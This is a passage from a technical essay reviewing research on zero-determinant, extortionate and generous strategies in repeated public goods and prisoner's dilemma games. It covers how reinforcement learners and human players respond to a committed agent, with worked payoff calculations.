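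However, CAPRI-4 returns to cooperation only under narrow conditions. Suppose it plays with three learners, two of which contribute steadily while the third starts defecting. If the third learner defects three times in a row and then contributes again, the agent defects once more to even the defection counts, and full cooperation resumes. After a fourth defection in a row, the counts differ by too much and the last rule applies, so the agent keeps defecting even if all three learners contribute. Without relying on mistakes, the learners would have to defect together for several rounds and then all contribute at once to bring the agent back. A learner that experiments for a few rounds could easily lose the agent's contribution permanently.

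Murase and Baek's tests support the same conclusion. When four copies of CAPRI-n played together and made a mistake in one of every 10,000 actions, they reached full cooperation 97.8% of the time. In groups of three and four with randomly drawn memory-one co-players, CAPRI-n mostly behaved like an unconditional defector.

Longer memory therefore helps players cooperate with copies of themselves more than it helps one player control others. *Five rules for friendly rivalry* notes that in two-player games, a well-designed memory-one strategy can already control the opponent's payoff, but what a strategy earns against itself may depend on how much it remembers. This agrees with Dimou and McAvoy's proof that longer memory doesn't expand the set of payoff relations a player can enforce. Evolution doesn't always favor friendly rivals. In the simulations in *Grouping promotes both partnership and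 rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023), they played only a minor role in well-mixed populations, where being either friendly or a rival was often enough. They became dominant when the population was divided into groups and players could remember three rounds.

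## What happens when the other agents actually learn?

A learner tries an action, receives a payoff and adjusts, without seeing the formulas that make contributing worthwhile. The committed agent's response may not affect the learner's payoff until a round or more later. Experiments with a single learner are mostly encouraging. Far fewer experiments put several learners in one group, and in those, cooperation often either failed to appear or would probably have appeared without the committed agent.

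### One learner and a fixed strategy

Without a committed agent, reinforcement learners tend to defect, even in pairs. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) traces this finding to a 1996 study by Sandholm and Crites, in which simple learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma tended to settle on permanent defection. Later work found the same for policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it has led to higher payoffs.

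A fixed opponent can change this. In *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reinforcement learner faced four fixed strategies. Against one that resembled tit-for-tat, the players' payoffs stayed almost equal. Another earned more than the learner for a long time, but the game ended in mutual cooperation.

Whether and how quickly a learning agent comes to cooperate depends on the fixed strategy it plays against. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) follows a selfish learner in a prisoner's dilemma. Against most fixed strategies, the learner does best by always defecting, and it learns to do so. Against win-stay lose-shift, it eventually cooperates, but this can take a long time, and the fixed player's payoff may drop in the meantime. Against tit-for-tat, it learns to cooperate quickly, and both players' payoffs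 rise throughout.

Even with two players, a learner may not end up cooperating. According to *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021), Press and Dyson conjectured from simulations that a selfish learner always ends up cooperating with a zero-determinant player that enforces a positive slope and takes the larger share. But McAvoy and colleagues warn that a learner that improves in small steps can get stuck after a bad start, because a strategy can be better than all its close neighbours and still be far from the best.

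Li and Hao took the step from pairs to groups. Their simulations use three players and r = 2, so each unit in the pot returns 0.67 to every player. Full cooperation yields 1 each and a lone defector gets 1.33. The fixed players all use win-stay lose-shift. The learners use a form of Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each action in each situation. With three players, the last round has eight possible outcomes, so a learner keeps 16 scores. It usually takes the action with the higher score and occasionally picks one at random, in order to explore. After each round, it moves the score of the action it took by a fraction of

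payoff − average payoff + best score in the new situation − old score.

The average payoff is the learner's running estimate of what it earns per round. The best score in the new situation lets the learner look ahead, because an action's score gradually falls if it leads to a bad situation.

In the first simulation, a single learner plays with two fixed players. If the learner defects after all three have been cooperating, it earns 0.33 more than its average, so defection looks attractive at first. But both fixed players then defect, and they cooperate again only after the learner has defected alongside them for a round and earned nothing. Over the two rounds, the learner earns 1.33 instead of 2. Once its scores reflect this loss, defecting scores 0.67 less than cooperating. Li and Hao's learner quickly learned to cooperate.

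The fixed strategies produced this result. If the two fixed players always contributed, the learner would earn more by defecting, and if they never contributed, it would lose 0.33 per round by contributing. However, two of the three players were committed agents, and the developer has only one.

### Two learners that adapt separately

The second simulation comes closest to the developer's plan. One player uses win-stay lose-shift and the other two learn independently. The learners begin as if everyone had just contributed, which should favour cooperation, but cooperation collapses.

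Li and Hao blame non-stationarity, meaning that each learner's best strategy shifts whenever another learner changes. Here, a learner's score for contributing is based on the other learner's past behaviour, so it is out of date as soon as that behaviour changes.

A second difficulty is selecting a good equilibrium, which would remain even if each learner could work out the consequences perfectly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) also lists this among the main obstacles for independent learners. The table illustrates the problem in Li and Hao's game by giving a learner's long-run payoff if both learners stick to one action.

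| | Other learner always contributes | Other learner never contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Learner always contributes | 1 | −0.33 |
| Learner never contributes | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Contributing is better for a learner only if the other learner also contributes. The committed agent helps, because defecting would be better whatever the other learner did if the agent never contributed. But a learner that is unsure about the other should contribute only if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to do so. Two learners that start out undecided will therefore tend towards defection.

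Exploration makes matters worse for the same reason that mistakes do. Suppose both learners have settled on contributing but pick a random action in 10% of rounds, so each defects 5% of the time. After any defection, the win-stay lose-shift agent stops contributing until both learners happen to defect in the same round. As a result, it contributes in just 2.5% of rounds, and each learner earns 0.33 instead of nearly 1. A learner that switched to defecting would earn 0.65. The learners can avoid this only if both learn to join the agent in a round of defection after every mixed round.

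In the first simulation, two of the three players followed this rule from the start, so the learner only had to learn its part. This may be as good an explanation for the different outcomes as non-stationarity. We can't tell which explanation is better from Li and Hao's results, because win-stay lose-shift is the only fixed strategy they tried on learners. Strict tit-for-tat also meets their conditions in this game, and it contributes again as soon as both learners do. With the same 10% exploration, two contributing learners would earn 0.92 each, and one that switched to defecting would still earn 0.65.

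Strict tit-for-tat would not solve the coordination problem in the group of four, though. If the three learners contribute independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the agent contributes with probability p₁p₂p₃ in the long run. The first learner's payoff is then

0.6(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₁p₂p₃) − p₁.

Raising p₁ increases this payoff only if p₂p₃ is above 2/3. When all three probabilities are equal, the threshold is about 0.82. If learners improve in small steps, those that start by contributing in 90% of rounds will rise to full cooperation, while those that start at 80% will fall to universal defection. With a fair agent, they fall to universal defection from any starting point, because contributing always lowers a learner's payoff by 0.2 per round.

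These calculations cover only learners that contribute at a steady rate. Li and Hao's learners can respond to the last round and could in principle learn to reciprocate with each other, which would strengthen the incentive to contribute. In the simulation, they did not learn to reciprocate well enough to keep cooperation going.

### Two learners that act as one

Cooperation returns in the third simulation, where the two learners form an alliance and learn as a single player with a joint payoff. Li and Hao present this as a game with a leader, in which the committed agent announces its strategy in advance and the learners coordinate their responses. The alliance faces a stationary environment because the committed agent's strategy is fixed and there are no other learners.

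The earlier calculation for blocs implies that the alliance would have contributed even if the third player had not used win-stay lose-shift. If the third player never contributed, the two allies would earn 0.33 each by contributing and nothing by defecting. If the third player always contributed, they would earn 1 each by contributing and 0.67 by defecting. The learners' cooperation is therefore not evidence that win-stay lose-shift made them cooperate.

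Choosing a different r would not have made the test more informative. In a group of three, cooperation-enforcing strategies exist only if r is above 1.5. Above that same value, an alliance of two gains by contributing even if the third player always defects. In larger groups, an alliance of all the learners starts to gain from contributing at a lower r than the strategies require. The alliance would therefore contribute in every game where such a strategy exists.

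Li and Hao don't report running the alliance against a fixed player that always defects or one that always contributes, which are the obvious controls. They also changed two things at once between the second and third simulations, because the alliance shares a payoff and knows the committed agent's strategy in advance. The shared payoff probably made the difference, since the algorithm they print has no input for an announced strategy. A simulation with two independent learners that knew the strategy would have shown which change mattered.

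The reliability of the results is also hard to judge, because Li and Hao do not give the learning rates, the exploration rate or the number of runs, and they describe the collapse as an example. Their learners always start from full cooperation, so the simulations do not test whether a committed agent could lead a group out of defection.

### Learners that choose from a short list

Hilbe and colleagues gave their adapting players an easier task in 2015. One player keeps a fixed strategy, and the others choose among five: always defect, an extortionate strategy, proportional tit-for-tat, a generous strategy and always contribute. The extortionate and generous strategies both have a slope of 0.8. At each step, one randomly chosen player considers a different strategy, and compares what it would earn in the current group with what it earns now. It then switches with probability

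1/(1 + e^(−10 × gain)).

A player switches 73% of the time if it would gain 0.1, half the time if the two payoffs are equal, and less than 1% of the time if it would lose 0.5. The process runs for 100,000 steps with r = 2.

In small groups, the fixed player's strategy has a large effect on the other players. They tend to become cooperative if it uses proportional tit-for-tat, the generous strategy or the extortionate one, and selfish if it always defects or always contributes. Proportional tit-for-tat also earns the fixed player more than any of the other four strategies. The fixed player's payoff falls as the group grows, whichever strategy it uses, and in groups of eight it has little influence left on the others.

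A calculation for the group of four suggests why group size matters so much. Suppose the fixed player uses proportional tit-for-tat and the three others start as unconditional defectors. Everyone earns 0. A player that switches to proportional tit-for-tat still earns 0 in the long run, so it may drift into that strategy by chance. Once two of the three have done so, the last one can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by always contributing, because the others then gradually start contributing too. It would gain nothing by doing this if the fixed player were an unconditional defector. In a group of eight, six players have to drift into proportional tit-for-tat before the seventh can gain 1 this way, which is much less likely.

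These players avoid most of the problems that Li and Hao's learners faced. They know the exact long-run payoff of each strategy, and only one player changes strategy at a time, so the others' strategies stay fixed while it compares its options. They also don't have to discover reciprocity, because three of the five strategies they can choose from are reciprocal. If one fixed player has little influence under these conditions, it is unlikely to have more among agents that must learn by trial and error.

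The eight-player result does not isolate the effect of group size, because r stays at 2 and each player's return on a contributed unit falls from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.25 in a group of eight. A committed agent can deter a lone defector only if this return is above 0.5, so the group of four is already at the limit. Larger groups with a higher r might respond better, and Hilbe and colleagues note that earlier work found that win-stay lose-shift remains successful when r/n stays constant.

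### Learners that copy others

Players may also learn by imitating those who earn more. Chen and colleagues study this in populations where players meet in random groups and nobody commits to a strategy. They set r at 0.75n so that the return on a contributed unit does not fall in larger groups. Players do the opposite of what they intended 0.1% of the time.

When generous players with a slope of 0.91 compete with unconditional defectors, generosity becomes the more common strategy in populations of at least 3 for pairs, 5 for groups of three and 12 for groups of five. In groups of ten, generous players lose at every population size tested.

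Chen and colleagues then expose a population of generous players to random memory-one strategies, one after another, and count how many it takes before one replaces generosity. If payoffs had no influence, the expected number would equal the size of the population. Generous players in medium-sized or large populations last longer than this in groups of two, three and five, but not in groups of ten. Holding r/n constant therefore does not remove the disadvantage of large groups. Generosity lasts longer if the slope is closer to 1.

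A committed agent faces another problem if the learners copy others in the same group. If one of the three learners in the running example defects and a strict tit-for-tat agent responds by no longer contributing, the defector earns 1.2 and the two remaining contributors earn 0.2 each. A learner that compares its payoff with the 1.4 it earned before has a reason to return to contributing, but one that compares its payoff with those of the others in the group will copy the defector. A developer who doesn't know how the learners learn therefore can't predict whether the agent's response will encourage cooperation or defection.

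### An agent that learns how to align another's incentives

So far, the developer has had to work out the committed agent's strategy by hand. McAvoy and colleagues describe how an agent can find such a strategy through experience, in games too complicated for a formula. They study stochastic games, in which the situation changes from round to round and affects the payoffs. In one example, two agents of different colours compete for coins, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent.

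Their theorem extends the cancelling sum behind Akin's lemma. The agent picks a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs plus a constant, and wants its long-run value to be zero. It then looks for a function ψ of the current situation and its own action such that, in every round, the weighted sum equals

ψ now − λ × (expected ψ in the next round) − (1 − λ) × (expected ψ at the start).

Here λ is the probability that the game continues. The ψ terms cancel when summed over the whole game with the appropriate weights, so the total is zero whatever the opponent does. In a game where each player's action adds a fixed amount to the payoffs, as in the public goods game, ψ is the agent's own part of the weighted sum, and the agent only has to correct for the last round.

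McAvoy and colleagues use one neural network for the strategy and another for ψ. After each round, the algorithm adjusts both to reduce the gap between the two sides of the equation. They call an agent trained this way an enforcer. It isn't trained to maximise its own payoff, and it doesn't need a cooperative partner to learn from. In a prisoner's dilemma that lasted 100 rounds on average, the enforcer played 100 randomly generated opponents one after another, with the goal of making the two players' payoffs equal. It learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

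The enforcer does not have to reach its goal exactly. In one game with two levels of cooperation, mild cooperation gives both players 2 and full cooperation gives them 1.5. McAvoy and colleagues set the enforcer a generous target that no strategy can achieve. The enforcer still learned a strategy under which a selfish opponent would earn the most by choosing mild cooperation, which is also the best outcome for both players. This agrees with Li and Hao's approach, in which an inequality is enough to create an incentive.

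The most relevant experiment for the developer pairs the enforcer with a policy-gradient learner. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which several rounds without payoffs follow each round that counts, so the learner has to connect its actions with much later consequences. Average payoffs over 100 runs rose slowly. In some runs, the players quickly reached the best outcome, while in others the learner made little progress. McAvoy and colleagues compare a run of each kind after 100 games and find that the enforcer had aligned the learner's incentives in both, but the less successful learner had trouble finding the best strategy.

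Giving a learner the right incentives and getting it to act on them are therefore separate problems, even with only two players. McAvoy and colleagues consider the second the learner's responsibility, but a developer who wants actual cooperation has to address both.

They also leave open when their approach would work with many agents. The agent can still use the cancelling sum, because it can treat all its co-players as one opponent. But McAvoy and colleagues describe the enforcer as effectively removing itself from the game. If it has one opponent, that leaves a single decision-maker, and whatever raises its payoff also raises the enforcer's, but three learners would still face the three-player dilemma described earlier. The enforcer would also need more experience to learn its strategy, since its co-players would have more joint actions.

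### Shaping how the others learn

Another approach, called opponent shaping, is to train an agent to take the others' learning into account. Unlike a committed agent's strategy, this agent's strategy changes during training, but a developer could freeze it before deployment. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes two main kinds of method. Methods such as LOLA anticipate the opponent's next update. They assume the opponent's learning rule is known, their estimates are noisy, and they ignore later effects on the opponent. Methods such as M-FOS treat a series of games as one long task. The opponent updates its strategy between games, and the agent learns from experience which behaviour leads to favourable updates.

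Duque and colleagues propose a simpler method, Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than the player's average result in the same situation. The method makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit the opponent if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and less likely if it has gone badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strategy agents learned this way was close to tit-for-tat when averaged over ten runs. The method assumes that opponents try to maximise their own payoff and choose better actions more often, but it doesn't have to simulate their updates.

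Duque and colleagues also applied their method to Commons Harvest, a seven-player game in which agents share a resource that they can exhaust by taking too much. The method achieved the best results reported for the game at the time. The test put five copies of the trained agent with two agents that exploited the resource, so it measured how well a majority of trained agents can cope with a few exploiters. The developer, however, has one agent among a majority of learners.

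*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two players. Leaving aside some constants, the quantity the agent learns from is

own advantage + (own past advantages) × (sum of the others' current advantages).

The formula multiplies every co-player's advantage by the same factor, the agent's past advantages, so it treats a co-player that helped the agent the same as one that harmed it. The committed agent has a similar limitation, since it can't single out a defector in a public goods game either.

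A few special agents can achieve much more when agents play in pairs. Wang, Han and Han (2011), in *Special Agents Can Promote Cooperation in the Population*, simulated a population in which every pair played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and agents that earned more left more copies of themselves. Without intervention, the population came to defect. They then added "shills", agents that follow the same rules of play but share information. A shill cooperates with another agent about as often as that agent has cooperated with shills so far. With enough shills, cooperation became the more profitable strategy and spread, even when players sometimes made mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single shill could suffice in theory if each pair played for long enough. A shill can reward one player and punish another, which the committed agent in a public goods game cannot do.

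Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation between two learners without an explicit shaping method. Their agents can adapt within a game by using the history of play, while training gradually changes their networks. During training, each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against randomly drawn memory-one strategies, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with both training methods tested. When they trained only against each other, or were told who their opponent was, they ended up defecting.

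Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that adapts to its opponent within a game can be exploited, and that two agents trying to exploit each other's adaptation push each other towards cooperation. Their result suggests that the learners' earlier training may matter as much as the strategy of the agent they meet. However, a developer who controls only one agent cannot control how the others were trained, and the experiments involved only two players at a time.

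### The missing experiment in larger groups

No one appears to have published an experiment in which one fixed zero-determinant agent plays a public goods game with several independent reinforcement learners. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues still described the field's typical set-up as one payoff controller facing one reinforcement learner. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers many studies of Q-learning in public goods games, but they mostly change the game or its surroundings, for example by adding rewards, reputations or the option not to take part. Some studies combine Q-learning with tit-for-tat, which is closer to the developer's plan, but they mix learning rules within a population rather than put a single committed agent in a fixed group.

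A useful first test would be to rerun Li and Hao's second simulation with r = 2.5 instead of 2. At r = 2, a learner in a group of three with a fair agent earns the same whether it contributes or defects. At r = 2.5, it would earn an extra 0.25 per round by contributing, whatever the other learner's steady contribution rate. This would remove the coordination problem, so if two independent learners still failed to cooperate with an agent using proportional tit-for-tat, the likely cause would be non-stationarity or slow learning. Runs in which the agent always contributes or always defects would serve as controls, since an independent learner does better by defecting in either case.

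The group of four at r = 2.4 needs a different test, because no single agent there can guarantee that contributing is worthwhile whatever the other learners do. The test would mainly vary how often the learners contribute at the start. For a strict tit-for-tat agent and learners that improve in small steps, the calculation above predicts cooperation if the learners' initial contribution rate is well above 82% and defection if it is well below.

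## Could the same agent extort the others?

The same agent could extort the learners if the developer changed one number in its strategy, the baseline. It might then earn more or less than a generous agent, depending on how the learners respond. Most of the evidence comes from two-player games, where a selfish target always has a reason to give in, but a single learner in the group of four at r = 2.4 has none.

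### The extortionate twin

If we set the baseline to 0 and keep the other parameters the same, the formula of Hilbe and colleagues gives the following probabilities of contributing for the extortionate version of the generous agent.

| Co-players who contributed (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent contributed | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.7 | 0.767 |
| After the agent defected | 0 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.2 |

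This twin appears to reciprocate, though somewhat unreliably. If J co-players contribute on average, it contributes in 2J/13 of the rounds, or 46% when all three learners contribute. Each player's share of the pot then averages 2.08, so each learner earns 1.08 and the agent earns 1.62. The generous twin would have contributed in every round, and all four players would have earned 1.4 each.

The generous twin contributes in an additional 7/13 of the rounds, whatever the learners do. If the learners don't change their behaviour, switching from generosity to extortion raises the agent's payoff by 0.22 per round and lowers each learner's by 0.32. But the agent also gains 0.54 for each additional contributor, so extortion stops being worthwhile if it lowers the learners' average contribution rate by more than 13 percentage points.

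Purely selfish learners have no reason to lower it, because both twins have the same κ and so offer the same incentives. The twins differ only in who keeps the surplus. If three learners start contributing together, for example, each goes from 0 to 1.08 under extortion and from 0.32 to 1.4 under generosity, a gain of 1.08 either way.

Extortion is also the safer choice for the agent. If the learners all end up defecting, the extortionate agent stops contributing and earns 0, while its generous counterpart keeps contributing in 54% of the rounds and loses 0.22 per round.

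### Demanding more weakens the incentive

The agent can demand a larger share by lowering the slope, but this also makes it less responsive. The table shows what happens in the group of four when all three learners contribute. The last column shows how much a learner's payoff changes when it contributes instead of defecting.

| Slope s | Extortion factor | κ | Agent contributes | Agent earns | Each learner earns | Learner's change |
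|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 1 | 0.33 | 100% | 1.40 | 1.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 85% | 1.46 | 1.31 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.23 | 70% | 1.52 | 1.22 | −0.26 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 46% | 1.62 | 1.08 | −0.31 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.04 | 13% | 1.75 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| 4/9 | 2.25 | 0 | 0% | 1.80 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

In the last row, the agent is a plain free rider.

A zero-determinant agent can give each learner an individual incentive to contribute only if r is above 3, and it can then gain little by extortion. At r = 3.5, the slope must stay above 7/9. At that limit, the agent earns 2.57 instead of the 2.5 from full cooperation, while each learner's payoff drops from 2.5 to 2. No other value of r lets the agent gain more than about 0.07 this way, because a high r returns most of each contribution to the contributor, so defecting saves little.

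A stricter strategy can extort more at r = 2.4. Suppose the agent contributes with probability 0.8 after a round in which all three learners contributed, and never otherwise. If the learners all contribute, they earn 1.28 each and the agent earns 1.48. A learner that defects alone gets only 1.2, so each does better by continuing to contribute. The agent could lower the probability to just above 2/3 and earn close to 1.53. Strict tit-for-tat is the same rule with probability 1, and both have the weakness that a learner gains by contributing only if the others nearly always do. Learners that start with equal contribution rates and improve in small steps must start at 82% to learn to contribute when the agent's probability is 1, and at 91% when it is 0.8.

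### Extortioners do badly against each other

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, asked whether extortion would survive in a population whose members play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs and change their strategies in small steps. Each player enforces a linear payoff relation whose baseline changes while its slope stays constant, as in Chen and colleagues' later work on groups. Two extortioners who meet end up with the payoff of mutual defection. In a large population, a player with a slightly higher baseline earns more from extortioners than extortioners earn from each other, so its strategy spreads. The baseline keeps rising until the population is generous.

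Small populations are different because a player gains a relative advantage by lowering a rival's payoff. In a population of N players, extortion is stable only if the slope is below 1/(N − 1), so the extortion factor must exceed N − 1. Any extortioner meets this condition in a population of two, but the factor must exceed 99 in a population of 100.

Extortion also helped populations escape from universal defection. An extortioner does no worse than the unconditional defectors around it, so extortion can spread among them by chance. Cooperating then gives a higher payoff than defecting. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen removed extortionate strategies from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

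A committed agent avoids this instability as long as it is the only extortioner. Two copies of the extortionate twin in the group of four would earn 1.27 each even if both remaining players always contributed, less than the 1.4 from full cooperation. Three copies would earn 0.78 each and leave the last player with nothing, and four would all earn 0. If several developers each deploy an extortioner in the same group, their agents will therefore earn less than they would from full cooperation.

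### People resisted, then gave in

Experiments are needed to show whether a real target gives in. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each against a computer program. The students didn't know that they were playing a program or how long the game would last. Two of the four programs were extortionate and two were generous. Each pair had one program with a slope of 1/3 and one with a slope of 2/3, so both kinds gave the students similar financial incentives. A student earned the most against any of the four by cooperating in every round.

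The extortionate programs beat their opponents, as the theory predicts, but earned only 19.2 and 20.8 cents per round. The generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents. Students cooperated in 34% of the rounds against extortionate programs and in 68% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 among those facing a generous program.

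Refusing to cooperate cost the students money. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. The researchers compare this to costly punishment and think a wish for fairness was an important motive. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

There may be a simpler explanation for much of the difference. Across the experiment, students cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22% after it had defected. A player who mechanically followed these two rates would in the long run cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones. That is about three quarters of the observed gap, and it doesn't require anyone to notice that the split is unfair. (The calculation is rough, because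 the two rates come from the same data and combine all four programs.)

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that the students had too little time to learn and resisted because they thought they were playing against a person. They tested the stronger extortionate program and the stronger generous one on 256 students. Half played 60 rounds and half played 500, and half of each group knew that their opponent was a computer.

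The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when the students played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. It then averaged 2.94 points per round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program, in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. The students cooperated about equally often with both programs, in 68% of rounds with the extortionate one and 65% with the generous one. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. In the 500-round games where students didn't know about the computer, the generous program still scored higher.

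The two experiments are therefore compatible. People may eventually accept a bad deal from a machine that they can't change, but they need time to discover that accepting earns them more points. Even then, the extortioner's average over the whole game fell slightly short of the 3 points from mutual cooperation, though it reached 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. The enforced payoff relations imply that the students earned about 1.65 points against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program.

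Resistance works differently in a group. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* points out that a player there can punish one of the others only by withholding cooperation from all of them. In the group of four, a learner that stops contributing in protest against the extortionate twin gains 0.31 per round, whereas the students lowered their own payoffs by protesting. The agent loses 0.54, less than the 0.69 that each of the two other learners loses.

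### Bonuses, power and high stakes

When people play against people, extortion seems to need an added incentive. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some pairs, one named player could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of the partner. In others, either player could win it. Without a bonus, students cooperated in 55% of the rounds, and some students' play resembled a generous strategy. With either kind of bonus, cooperation fell to 35% and extortion-like play appeared.

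The partners of these extortioners often fought back by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players did in the pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only with the €10 bonus, which was more than a player in the bonus games earned on average from all 49 rounds. Becks and Milinski had to infer the strategies from correlations between cooperation and payoffs, so they identified players who behaved like extortioners but did not show that anyone used an exact zero-determinant strategy.

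Unequal power can have a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student, the central player, played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others. In one version, the central player could replace one of these partners every ten rounds with another student, who had been waiting and earning nothing. The researchers counted central players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. Of the 29 central players who could replace a partner, 13 were extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who couldn't.

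These 13 earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while their partners earned only 16.1. The other central players, who had the same power, earned 22.1. Even the 13 earned less than the 30 cents that steady mutual cooperation would have paid. Their extortion depended heavily on the threat of replacement, as central players replaced uncooperative partners about three times as often as cooperative ones. An agent in a public goods game can't make that threat.

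The outcome also depends on whether the target can see what the extortioner is committed to. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, studied a trust game in which only one role can extort. A player in this role might cooperate three quarters of the time and rely on the target to always cooperate. If the target sees only the latest action, they can't tell whether a defection is within the agreed rate or a sign that the extortioner has started defecting more often. The target then has no good way to punish the extra defections without also punishing the agreed ones.

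In the experiment, participants met a new partner each round. When targets could see how often the would-be extortioner had cooperated so far, 10 of 29 players in the extortioner's role earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. When players submitted strategies in advance and targets could respond to the exact probability of cooperation, 17 of 29 did. None did when targets saw only the last action. A developer who wants to extort learners might therefore do better by publishing the agent's strategy, provided they can use this information.

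Experiments on extortion in larger groups are rare. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) used a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each player received €40 and could contribute to a common account over ten rounds. The group's target was half of all the money. If the group missed it, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost what they had kept. The same groups played three such games in a row.

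Some players consistently gave less than half, and in groups of six the others increasingly made up the difference. By the third game, they did so fully in 13 of 15 groups, compared with only 7 of 15 when groups had 18 players. Milinski and colleagues call the low contributors extortioners and suggest that the others accepted this because resisting risked everything they had left.

This is weak evidence about the public goods game, though. When a group is just short of its target, one player's extra contribution can save everyone's money, including that player's own. In the group of four, no contribution has this effect, and a learner that makes up for the agent's missing units only loses more. The experiment also can't distinguish an extortioner who gets others to give more from a free rider who happens to be in a generous group.

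### Strategies that don't bend

A target could also commit to a strategy of its own. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy unbending if demanding more against it lowers an extortioner's payoff. The extortioner then does best with an extortion factor of 1, which means an equal split. Their definition also requires that the extortioner's reaction strength φ has no effect on the payoffs.

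Generous zero-determinant strategies are unbending in two-player games. The generous player and the extortioner each enforce a linear relation between their payoffs, so the payoffs must lie where the two lines cross. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and the generous player's line has a slope of 1/2. An extortioner gets 3 with an extortion factor of 1, 2.33 with a factor of 2, and 2.2 with a factor of 3. Its payoff keeps falling toward 2 as the factor grows, because each increase moves the crossing point down the generous player's line.

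Every zero-determinant strategy with a positive slope below 1 is unbending if its baseline is above the payoff of mutual defection. PSO Gambler, a strategy that an optimisation program found by searching for high scores, is also unbending. Win-stay lose-shift is unbending only if a cooperator and a defector together earn less than two defectors, so it is never unbending in a public goods game, where each contribution raises the group's total.

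Chen and Fu also let the other player learn freely how often to cooperate after each of its opponent's two actions. Against a fixed zero-determinant player of the unbending kind, the learner always moved towards returning every act of cooperation. Against strategies like PSO Gambler, it could end up always defecting, depending on where it started. A companion paper, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), shows that the learner's highest payoff against strategies like PSO Gambler still comes from returning cooperation if the benefit of cooperating is at least about 1.62 times its cost. However, a learner that improves in small steps may not reach that payoff.

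*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) extends the idea to populations whose players interact with their neighbours. The strategy PSO Gambler kept an almost constant share of the population as the extortion factor increased, and its presence made cooperation more resilient.

Unbending learners in the group of four are protected from extortion only if there are enough of them. Suppose all three learners use a generous strategy with a slope of 0.8. Everyone earns 1.4 if the agent is fair. If it switches to its extortionate version with s = 2/3, it earns only 1.15 and each learner earns 0.76. But extorting the whole group becomes profitable if some learners contribute no matter what the agent does. The extortionate agent earns 1.42 if one of the three always contributes and 1.55 if two do.

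At a slope of exactly 2/3, three generous learners hold the agent's payoff at 1.4, so it neither gains nor loses by extorting them. Three learners that use proportional tit-for-tat force all four payoffs to be equal, as they did with the generous twin. The extortionate agent's baseline makes that shared payoff 0, the worst outcome for the group, whereas the generous twin's baseline made it 1.4, the best.

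### Can learners tell that they are being extorted?

To resist selectively, a player first has to recognise extortion. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, developed a test that uses only the history of play. It has three steps:

- Count how often the player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes.
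- Find the extortionate strategy that comes closest to these four rates, and read off its extortion factor.
- Measure the remaining distance. A large distance means that the player is not extorting.

The test needs a lot of data. In a 20-round example, a player whose true probabilities were 0.89, 0.5, 0.33 and 0 appeared to have probabilities of 1, 0.2, 0.375 and 0. With matches of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times, the test recovered the extortion factors almost exactly.

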